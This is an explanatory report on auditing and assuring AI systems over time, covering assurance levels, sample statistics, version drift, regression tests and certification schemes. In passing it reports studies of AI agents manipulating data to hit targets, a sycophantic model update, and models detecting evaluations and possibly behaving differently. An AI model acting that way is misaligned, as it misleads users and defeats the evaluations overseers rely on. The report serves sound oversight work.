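Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI needs a finer scale, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They designed the levels for frontier model developers, so the levels don't directly cover the software company, which only builds on somebody else's model. But they argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

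| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; sample logs, safety documents, decision records and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
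| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; full access for several audit teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

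The last two estimates assumed that large investments would begin soon. The proposal's rough prices are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The lower levels are mainly for finding honest mistakes. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditors largely take the company's word for everything else, so they can't rule out that staff ignore the documents or that the company is hiding something. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count a review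 of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the evaluation organisation METR among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

At AAL-2, the auditors rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they test is the one the company has deployed. They can detect negligence, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. But they assume that those areas are typical of the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a sophisticated fraud or an undisclosed training run.

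Deception becomes a main target at AAL-3. The auditors can examine any part of the company and track its computing power, which makes it hard to train a large model in secret. They should catch most concealment, but they still have to assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 removes most of the remaining need for trust. It borrows from arms control treaty verification, and its auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs by a company that exploits every chance to cheat. The proposal's summary says that auditors at this level can rule out significant deception, but the detailed description qualifies this, allowing for completely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

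These levels don't correspond exactly to the accountants' two. The proposal's glossary equates AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, but under the IAASB's standard, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance must reduce the risk of missing a misstatement, whether intentional or not, to an acceptably low level. An audit that assumes the company isn't deceiving anyone doesn't meet that requirement, at least where the company has a real motive to cheat.

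The AALs also combine the auditor's confidence with the scope and duration of the audit, which accountants keep separate. Moving up the scale increases confidence, but it also extends the audit from one system to the whole company and from a few weeks to permanent monitoring. Under the accountants' rules, a practitioner could give reasonable assurance on one narrow statement about one version of a system on one day. Combining them makes some sense for frontier developers, because an auditor who leaves after three weeks can't know whether the company started a secret training run afterwards. But a low AAL can mean either that the auditor is unsure or that the audit covered little, and a reader has to check the report to find out which.

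### Two questions, not one

The contrast between "periodic assurance" and "one-off evaluation" also mixes two questions. One is what kind of conclusion somebody gives: a measurement, or a statement that others may rely on. The other is how often they renew it. All four combinations are possible:

| | Once | Renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An outside firm runs the leakage test in January and reports 2 leaks in 2,000 drafts | The software company runs the test every week and tracks the rate |
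| Assurance | An auditor concludes in January that the company's leakage statement is fairly stated | The auditor examines new evidence and gives a new conclusion every year, or after each major change |

Repeating the in-house benchmark every week does not make it assurance. After a year, the software company has 52 results, which may be very useful to engineers who want to see when a change has made leaks more common. The retailer, however, still has to trust the company's account of all 52. Under the UK government's broader definition, the company's own measuring and reporting could count as assurance, but the retailer would be no better able to check it. Brown argues that automated monitoring is itself software, and that somebody independent has to evaluate its metrics and thresholds before others can rely on it. Brown heads a firm that sells such evaluations and so has an interest in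 this conclusion, but the argument holds for the weekly benchmark, because if the program that searches for phone numbers misses those with unusual spacing, it will miss them every week.

An auditor could turn the weekly results into assurance by examining the program and the records, then concluding in December that the company ran the test as described all year. This would be a single conclusion covering 52 tests. Accountants distinguish conclusions about a point in time from conclusions about a period, and a conclusion about the past twelve months doesn't cover the month that follows.

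A single audit report, by contrast, is assurance without renewal. The January report on version 4 is still an assurance report even though nobody repeats it. The release of version 5 doesn't make it false, but the retailer is then using a product that the report doesn't cover. In Brown's example, an audit from March may no longer be useful for judging the system in use in September. How quickly an audit goes out of date depends on how the system changes. Renewing the conclusion more often doesn't strengthen the evidence behind it, so an auditor who interviews two engineers every month gives current but weak assurance.

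An uninvited benchmark is harder to classify. Suppose a university group subscribes to the assistant, runs its own leakage test and publishes the rate. The group is independent. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, define "third-party" as strictly as the advocacy groups that NTIA cites, and their definition would include the university group and exclude the hired auditor. But independence alone doesn't make the result assurance, because the group reports a measurement without a conclusion at a stated level and can't check whether the subscription version matches the one the retailer uses.

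An assurance engagement doesn't require the company's invitation. The IAASB allows somebody other than the responsible party to commission one, so a regulator or a group of customers could hire a practitioner to examine the assistant. The practitioner might struggle to get enough evidence, since a company that didn't ask for the examination may not open its records. An outside benchmark that documents a single leak can still refute a claim that the assistant never leaks, even though the benchmark isn't assurance.

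The last case is a certificate for a management system. A certification body might confirm that the software company has named somebody responsible for AI risks, keeps a register of those risks and reviews incidents, and might return every year to check. This is assurance that is renewed, so it belongs in the bottom right of the table. But the certification body may never have tested the assistant on any tickets. The certificate gives the retailer good grounds to believe that the company has a process for dealing with leaks, but the retailer still has no measurement of how many leaks there are.

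The table can't settle this case because the difficulty is in what was assessed. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole from one part of it. They are mainly concerned with people who test a model and draw conclusions about the company. A retailer that took the certificate as proof of a safe product would be making the same error in reverse, drawing a conclusion about the product from evidence about the company. A buyer should therefore ask what the conclusion is about before asking how strong or recent it is.

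### Whether the criteria are good enough

Critics can object, with strong evidence, that assurance on AI safety is premature because there are no agreed criteria for auditors to measure safety against. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to spread quickly, acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. *Mind the Gap*, an undated overview from Stanford University, says that assurance is now possible for some narrower uses of AI but is still at an early stage for large language models and generative AI. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about performance and risk but disagreed on how to apply the necessary skills. Some felt that standards often constrain the work and its results.

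The accountants' own rules support the objection. The IAASB warns that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor who doesn't know what "safe" means can't solve the problem by giving only limited assurance.

An auditor can narrow the claim. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the IAASB allows assurance on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. A company can have criteria designed for a single engagement instead of taking them from a law or a standards body, provided that they don't mislead the report's users. Under these rules, an auditor can report on planted phone numbers without anyone first defining safety. Claims about process may be even easier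 to assure, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran, or whether it followed its own rules before a release.

Even narrow criteria can be unreliable in the accountants' sense. The two institutes in Baek and colleagues' leakage study used the same marking criteria but scored the same model very differently in their separate test environments. To be reliable, the criteria for a leakage claim would also have to specify the test environment, including what the store of past tickets contains and which tools the assistant can use. The conclusion would then be more dependable, but it would apply to a more artificial situation.

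Narrowing the scope also gives companies an incentive to seek assurance on whatever is easiest to pass. The software company could buy a report on phone numbers and leave out passwords, which leak more often. When an engagement covers only part of a subject, IAASB suggests that the practitioner consider whether that part meets the users' needs, and whether the company is leaving out more important matters with worse results. This safeguard depends on the judgement of a practitioner whom the company is paying.

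The objection therefore holds for broad conclusions such as "this assistant is safe", which no auditor can yet support at any level, but not for specific ones. A retailer that knows which failures would hurt it most could write them into the criteria before the audit begins. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to serve a rational purpose when its users have helped choose the criteria.

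## What a single evaluation shows, and for how long

The retailer and the software company might agree on a narrow criterion: at most 0.5% of drafts may contain a stranger's phone number. At 1,000 tickets a day that still allows five leaks a day, but it gives a tester something definite to measure. An outside firm tests the assistant in January and reports that it passes, and the retailer relies on the report throughout a two-year contract. The argument against doing so has four steps:

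1. A test result holds for the version and configuration that the firm tested.
2. Deployed systems change.
3. Some of the changes alter behaviour that matters for safety.
4. The result therefore loses value as a reason to rely on the system, unless something links it to the system now in use.

This argument assumes that the result was right in January. A result can be misleading even on the day of the test, because the sample was too small or the test measured the wrong thing.

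### How much a sample can prove

If the assistant leaked in exactly 0.5% of drafts, the chance of seeing no leak in 598 independent drafts would be just under 5%. So 598 clean drafts let the firm say with 95% confidence that the true rate is under the limit.

Once leaks appear, the firm needs to test many more drafts to show that the assistant meets the criterion. Three leaks in 1,000 drafts is a rate of 0.3%, which is within the criterion. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.77% would still produce three or fewer leaks in one test out of twenty, so the one-sided upper limit is about 0.77%, which is above the criterion. Twelve leaks in 4,000 drafts is the same rate, but the larger sample lowers the upper limit to about 0.49%, just inside the criterion.

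These figures assume that the drafts are independent. The software company's December test, which found 2 leaks in 2,000 drafts, used 200 tickets ten times each. A ticket that causes no leak the first time probably won't cause one the second time, so a repeat adds less information than a new ticket. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites a finding that 18–28% of prompts get a different decision when the tester varies the temperature and the random seed, while the rest get the same decision each time.

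Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of drafts per ticket and *ρ* measures how alike the drafts from one ticket are, from 0 (no more alike than drafts from different tickets) to 1 (always the same outcome). With ten drafts per ticket and *ρ* = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 2,000 drafts give about as much information as 714 independent ones. For the December drafts, the correction raises the upper limit from about 0.31%, the limit calculated as if the drafts were independent, to roughly 0.6%, which changes the assistant's result from a pass to a fail.

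*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025, since updated to cover models from 2026) tests AI agents in 40 scenarios, each with two variants, where a performance target gives them an incentive to break a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs. Because the two variants of a scenario are related, the researchers counted 40 independent units and calculated an upper bound of 8.81% on the failure rate. Counting all 80 runs as independent would have given about 4.5%. Even a perfect score on this benchmark would therefore be very weak evidence that an agent meets a failure-rate limit of 0.5%.

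The program that counts the leaks can also be wrong. If it catches only 80% of them, the firm needs 748 clean drafts instead of 598, and the upper limit for 12 detected leaks in 4,000 drafts rises from 0.49% to about 0.61%. False alarms are easier to deal with than missed leaks, because a person can find them by reading the few drafts that the program flags. Finding missed leaks means reading drafts that it didn't flag.

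Using an LLM to mark answers adds a larger uncertainty, which a confidence limit does not cover. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one LLM marked the answers of six models under 12 versions of its marking instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation across the six models came from rewording that left the structure and framing of the instructions unchanged.

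### Whether the test measures the right thing

An evaluation can produce accurate results and still miss a problem it wasn't designed to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. These results may all have been accurate, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

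The leakage test has the same weakness if the retailer uses it as evidence about privacy in general, because a draft can reveal a customer's illness without including a phone number.

Test conditions may also differ from ordinary use. Two scenarios in the benchmark on constraint violations ask an agent to do nearly the same work, checking whether experimental data meet certain statistical thresholds and writing a report. When the agent was preparing a journal submission, 66.7% of runs were misaligned, often because the model manipulated the data. When it was preparing an application to renew a research grant, 4.5% were. The benchmark includes only about two dozen runs of each scenario, but the small sample can't explain the difference. A tester who ran only the grant scenario would have had a much better opinion of the models. The users matter as well. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*,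 a set of interviews with people who test AI, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence points out that marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults changes what an evaluator has to look for.

Repeating the test won't reveal such problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, explains that rerunning the same prompts checks whether the computation is repeatable, while changing the wording, answer order or conversation history checks whether the measurement is robust. It cites an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, whose accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points with subtle changes in prompt formatting. For the support assistant, the tester could rewrite the 200 tickets in the style of real customers, with typing errors and irrelevant details, and see whether the leakage rate changes.

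A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. In 96% of runs in one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, applies this distinction to Anthropic's audits of the model. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of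 the change in the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a test result for the effect. A store full of invented customers might well look artificial, and if the model in the support assistant took more care whenever a ticket looked artificial, the leakage test would give too low a rate.

### Which system the result describes

Even a sound and relevant result applies only to the system tested. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. The summary dates METR's observations to 23 September, identifies the model snapshot tested and refers readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. Readers can therefore tell that the findings were almost seven weeks old when published.

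Most results are harder to trace. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) divide a safety claim into two assertions. In the retailer's case, the first is that somebody tested a configuration of the assistant and found a leakage rate under 0.5%. The second is that anyone who now uses the assistant under the same name gets that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if the name leads to the same known configuration in every context where people want to use the claim, such as different dates, regions or types of account. If the configuration varies, the claim is "unbound". It may be true of the tested system, but later users can't tell whether they are using that system.

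A security report on ordinary software can usually identify exactly what was tested by quoting a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. A hosted AI system has no such code. Its name refers to a combination of model, prompts, filters, retrieval, hardware and serving software, and the provider can update each of these separately.

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole from one part:

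- *Configuration drift* means that prompts, filters, tools or data change after the test and alter the system's behaviour. The software company might loosen an output filter that blocks too many harmless drafts. The same error occurs if the auditor tested a staging copy that never matched the live product.
- *Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved of several systems. The main version of the assistant may pass while a preview version for selected customers has weaker filters.
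- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that copies facts faithfully and a retrieval system that finds the most similar past ticket may each pass their own tests, and together put a stranger's number into a draft.
- A company may protect its public product well and its internal systems badly. Anyone who stole the model could then use it without the product's safeguards.

Only configuration drift necessarily involves time. The other three can make a result misleading on the day the auditor signs it, and for AI agents the third is hard to avoid. Brown, of the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that a repeatable test of a whole agent is very difficult. If the client hasn't built the infrastructure for such a test, an outside auditor can at best red team the agent, or test its components one at a time and judge the agent from the combined results.

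### How often systems change

Providers don't always announce changes. OpenAI expected the effects of its sycophantic April update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. By the time it explained that update, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models to other companies' software. For more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers tested whether averages from different periods differed by more than chance would explain.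 They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, at 7 of the 10 providers.

The other 160 endpoints, about 85%, showed no change that the method could detect, so a model behind an endpoint can stay the same for months. Chauvin and colleagues recorded 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at Chutes and 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes come at random, an endpoint has about an 82% chance of staying unchanged for three months at the first rate and a 58% chance at the second. These figures are rough because the method works only where a provider reveals the model's token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints available through one large gateway do.

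The figures also understate how often the support assistant changes. The software company can edit the assistant's system prompt or adjust a filter at any time, and the store of past tickets grows every day. A check on the underlying model would not detect any of these changes.

### How much behaviour changes

A detectable change need not affect safety. Moving a model to new hardware, for example, may shift its probabilities slightly without causing any more leaks. Researchers can test whether a change matters by giving both versions the same test. The benchmark on constraint violations did this for nine pairs of models, using the same 40 scenarios and four LLM markers.

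| Model | Versions | Misaligned runs, old version | Misaligned runs, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
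| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance could explain. An evaluation of GPT-5.1 would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.5, while an evaluation of the older version of Kimi K2 would have been a fairly good guide to the newer one, and nobody could have known this without testing the new versions.

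Other studies also found changes in both directions. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for prompts that make Google's Gemma models misbehave. The search's success rate was higher against Gemma 3 (33.7%) than against Gemma 2, then fell to 12.3% against Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, which may have disrupted its safety training, though the data don't establish this.

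*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from four model families. Attacks were more successful against the newer GPT and Claude models (by 8% and 10%) and less successful against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models (by 7% and 5%). For GPT, success rose by 18% for attacks that included images but fell by 4% for text-only attacks, so a customer who repeated only the text tests would have concluded that the new model was safer.

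*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), by contrast, measured how readily models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, and found that this varied less within a model family than between families. It concludes that one snapshot is reasonably representative of models with the same kind of safety training. Its comparison across generations covers only a few versions of Llama and Qwen and one set of prompts about toxic language. The finding doesn't contradict the results for Grok and GPT, which concern agents under pressure to reach a target. A retailer could reasonably expect a new version to refuse insults about as often as the old one, but that gives it little reason to expect the same leakage rate.

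Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents unrelated to Stanford's overview of the same name, gave six models system prompts that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. Claude's share of safe tool calls ranged from 74% under the least favourable prompt to 95% under the most favourable, and GPT-5.2's ranged from 16% to 73%. So an evaluation of GPT-5.2 under one prompt would reveal very little about a product that used another. However, the researchers deliberately chose prompts that differed, and a typical edit to the support assistant's prompt would probably have a smaller effect.

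Accidental changes can be just as serious. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes an update on 7 July 2025 to code that fed instructions to the Grok chatbot on X. The update restored old instructions that the developers had meant to retire and was live for 16 hours. A favourable test result from 6 July would have been out of date within two days.

### Freezing the version

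The software company could try to stop the changes. Many providers offer a dated version of a model that is supposed to stay the same, and the company could promise not to change its own prompt and filters during the contract. If the system in use is the same one the firm tested, the January result still describes it.

Customers can't easily check whether a frozen version has stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis examined the most detailed information available for this purpose, a code that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration behind it. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name, including the dated versions, led to a stable enough configuration. A new code doesn't prove that the model behaved differently, but these results mean that a customer can't use the code to show that the tested system is still in place.

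Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two better links. With the provider's cooperation, its computers could produce cryptographic proof of what they are running. Alternatively, outsiders could monitor the system's behaviour for signs of change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests 131 endpoints for changes using inputs on which a model is almost tied between two answers, since even a tiny modification can change which one it gives. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint, so that the set remains usable after a change. Both methods are meant to detect changes, but neither measures whether the assistant now leaks more. A dishonest provider that knew the prompts could also tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.

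A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has a much stronger case that its test result still applies. It can keep the exact files, record their hashes and show an auditor that the model hasn't changed. But by keeping the old version, it gives up the safety fixes in newer ones, and it still can't freeze everything. The store of past tickets has to grow for the assistant to remain useful, and what customers write may change too. After a data breach at a delivery company, for instance, far more tickets might include phone numbers than the 200 in the test.

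### Automated regression tests

Another approach is to accept that the system will change and use software to repeat the test after each update, which developers call regression testing. This is the most practical way to connect an old result to a new version, but its value depends on what the tests can detect.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems safely, proposes comparing version *t* with version *t* + 1 using the statistic *D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)], where *x* is a request and *g* is the kind of outcome the system chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the kind of outcome changes. If the old assistant answered a ticket and the new one passes it to an employee, the ticket counts towards *D*, and somebody should find out why. A change from giving the retailer's number to giving a stranger's doesn't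 count, because both outcomes are answers. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well, and adding fresh requests to the permanent set.

Tests need fresh requests because a new version of a model may fail where the old one did not. In the Gemma study, only 1.4–7.9% of the harmful attacks found against one generation worked on another. A developer who reran old attacks on each new model would see most of them fail, even if a new search would find many other weaknesses.

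Even a careful developer's tests can miss a loss of quality, as happened with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. In April 2026, the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line four days after releasing it. Another fault in the same period made the tool lose its earlier reasoning. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed this fault, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

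Those faults affected the quality of programming work, but rare safety failures are even harder to catch. If an edit raised the leakage rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, the assistant would no longer meet the criterion. The software company would need about 6,000 independent drafts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Checking 50 tickets after every edit would reveal a serious breakdown but would almost never detect this increase. Regression tests can therefore keep a result useful for longer if they are large enough and cover the right failures.

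### When one evaluation is enough

Fathom argues that nobody can test an AI system once and declare it verified, because the same input can produce different outputs depending on the version, the settings or chance. A tester can account for chance within a single evaluation by collecting enough outputs, so only changes to the system or its use require a new evaluation.

Some decisions don't depend on what happens later. If the January test finds leaks in 5% of drafts, the retailer can turn the product down, and a later improvement won't make that decision unreasonable. A retailer with a backlog of 3,000 tickets might also use the assistant for one weekend, in a configuration that the software company has just tested and agrees not to change. The retailer then stops relying on the test result before it has had much time to go out of date.

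A wide margin helps too. Ten thousand independent drafts without a leak would put the upper limit at about 0.03%, so the true rate could rise more than tenfold before it broke the criterion. That margin would be comfortable if the software company made only small edits, but it wouldn't protect against a fault like the one that affected Grok. If an employee carefully checked every draft before sending it, they would usually catch a leak that the assistant introduced in February. The retailer can't count on such careful checking, so it has much more reason to ask for a new result when the assistant changes.

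## Periodic, event-triggered and continuous assurance

If the January conclusion is to hold throughout a two-year contract, somebody has to keep renewing it. ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard for conformity assessment, calls this surveillance: repeating assessment activities systematically as a basis for keeping a statement of conformity valid. There are three ways to decide when to repeat them:

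- Periodic assurance follows the calendar. An auditor returns every quarter or every year, whether or not anything has changed.
- An event-triggered review follows a change or an incident, such as a new model or a leaked phone number.
- Continuous assurance rests on automated, recurring measurement against thresholds that somebody approved in advance.

Continuous assurance differs from periodic assurance more in method than in frequency. An automated scan that runs once a week counts as continuous, while an auditor who visited every week and formed a fresh judgement each time would be giving periodic assurance.

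### Certificates that follow a calendar

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certificates last three years. A certification body audits the whole management system at the start, conducts a smaller surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and conducts a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

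Surveillance audits don't cover everything each time. According to StartISO's *Module 5*, an online guide to certification, the surveillance visits cover subjects such as complaints, corrective actions and changes to the management system, and rotate through other areas. In its example, the first visit covers development, testing and data governance, and the second covers deployment, incident management and vendors. An auditor on this schedule might examine how the software company handles incidents at the initial audit and not look closely again for about two years.

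The certification body can act sooner if it has a reason to, since its rules also provide for special audits and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, as iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* outlines. But the body assesses the management system, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains, so even audits that keep to schedule do not produce a new leakage rate.

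AIUC-1, a newer scheme, does include regular tests of behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 to certify AI agents, so it would suit the support assistant if the assistant sent its own replies. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports more than 50 controls in six domains, including security, reliability, and data and privacy. The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios derived from real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

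AIUC-1 combines quarterly red teaming with an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*. The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if technical testing takes place at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* require third parties to carry out the quarterly tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs. An audit firm writes the final report and AIUC issues the certificate, according to *AIUC-1*, a page from the audit firm Sensiba.

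Quarterly testing is frequent for certification but infrequent for software. Suppose the software company edits its system prompt the day after a test, and the edit raises the leakage rate to 1%. At 1,000 tickets a day, the assistant would write about 900 leaking drafts before the next quarterly test.

The total number of tests can also be misleading when they are split across several kinds of failure. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform aIQ Capture had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. These covered false statements, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an input hijack the agent, among other failures. If 100 of the tests concerned one kind of failure and the platform passed them all, the true rate of that failure could still be as high as 3%.

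In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering a certification that the two organisations call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). SOC 2 is an older kind of report in which licensed accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. AICPA is revising the criteria for these reports and opened a consultation the same month (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

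BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* distinguishes two types of SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report assesses controls at one moment, and a Type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period, typically several months. A Type 2 report could show the retailer that only authorised staff had access to past tickets between January and June, which red teaming would not. The AIUC-1 tests could then add evidence about the agent's behaviour. Some vendors had already combined the two. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for audit firms, held a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it earned AIUC-1 in May.

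### Which changes are material

Most schemes have a rule about changes, but it is often vague. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct auditors to confirm that independent audits take place at least once a year and include "any material changes (e.g., new model architectures)". A new architecture is clearly a material change, but developers rarely introduce one, whereas a software company may edit its prompt every week.

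Certification bodies in other fields usually decide case by case whether a change calls for an extra audit. AACI certifies healthcare organisations for three years at a time. Its policy *Changes that affect the certificate* requires them to report relevant changes, and AACI then decides whether to carry out an extra audit. The weak point is the reporting, because the organisation knows about a change before anyone else and saves money if it treats the change as too small to report.

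For the support assistant, whether a change is material depends on which claim the retailer relies on. If the claim is that at most 0.5% of drafts contain a stranger's phone number, a reasonable set of responses might be:

| Change or event | Why it matters for the claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New foundation model | Any behaviour may differ | Repeat the whole leakage test, with fresh red teaming |
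| New tool, such as one that sends email | Data can leave by a route the test never covered | Extend the test before repeating it |
| Looser output filter | Leaks that the filter used to stop may reach employees | Repeat the leakage test |
| Edited system prompt | Effects range from none to severe | Run a regression test, then the full test if results shift |
| Much larger store of past tickets | Retrieval has more personal data to choose from | Repeat the test with a store of the new size |
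| A customer receives a stranger's number | The test may have missed a cause | Find the cause and check whether the test covers it |

The margin matters too. With an upper limit of 0.03% instead of 0.49%, the January result would leave room for many small edits.

Incidents are hard to use as triggers. The retailer's criterion allows up to five leaks a day, so one leaked number doesn't show that the assistant has broken it, and a rule that called the auditor back after every leak could do so every day. A better trigger would be a kind of leak that the test didn't cover, an unusually harmful leak, or a run of leaks that would rarely occur by chance.

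A full audit after every material change would be expensive. *AssuranceOps*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, proposes a way to repeat less of the work. DNV builds an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Its example is the claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog, which depends partly on a vision model coping with poor visibility and partly on the navigation system remaining robust. When something changes, the engineers identify which parts of the argument it affects, gather new evidence for those parts and reuse the rest.

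An assurance case for the assistant might include the claim that leaks are rare because retrieval seldom fetches another customer's file and the output filter blocks most of the numbers that get through. If the filter were replaced, the evidence about retrieval would still hold and the retrieval tests would not need repeating, provided the argument is right about how the parts depend on each other. Since safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole, somebody should still run a small test of the complete assistant after each material change.

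Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification of a frontier AI system, such as how large a change in capability has to be. The retailer and the software company can agree on their own triggers by writing a list like the one above into their contract.

### APRA's criticism of point-in-time methods

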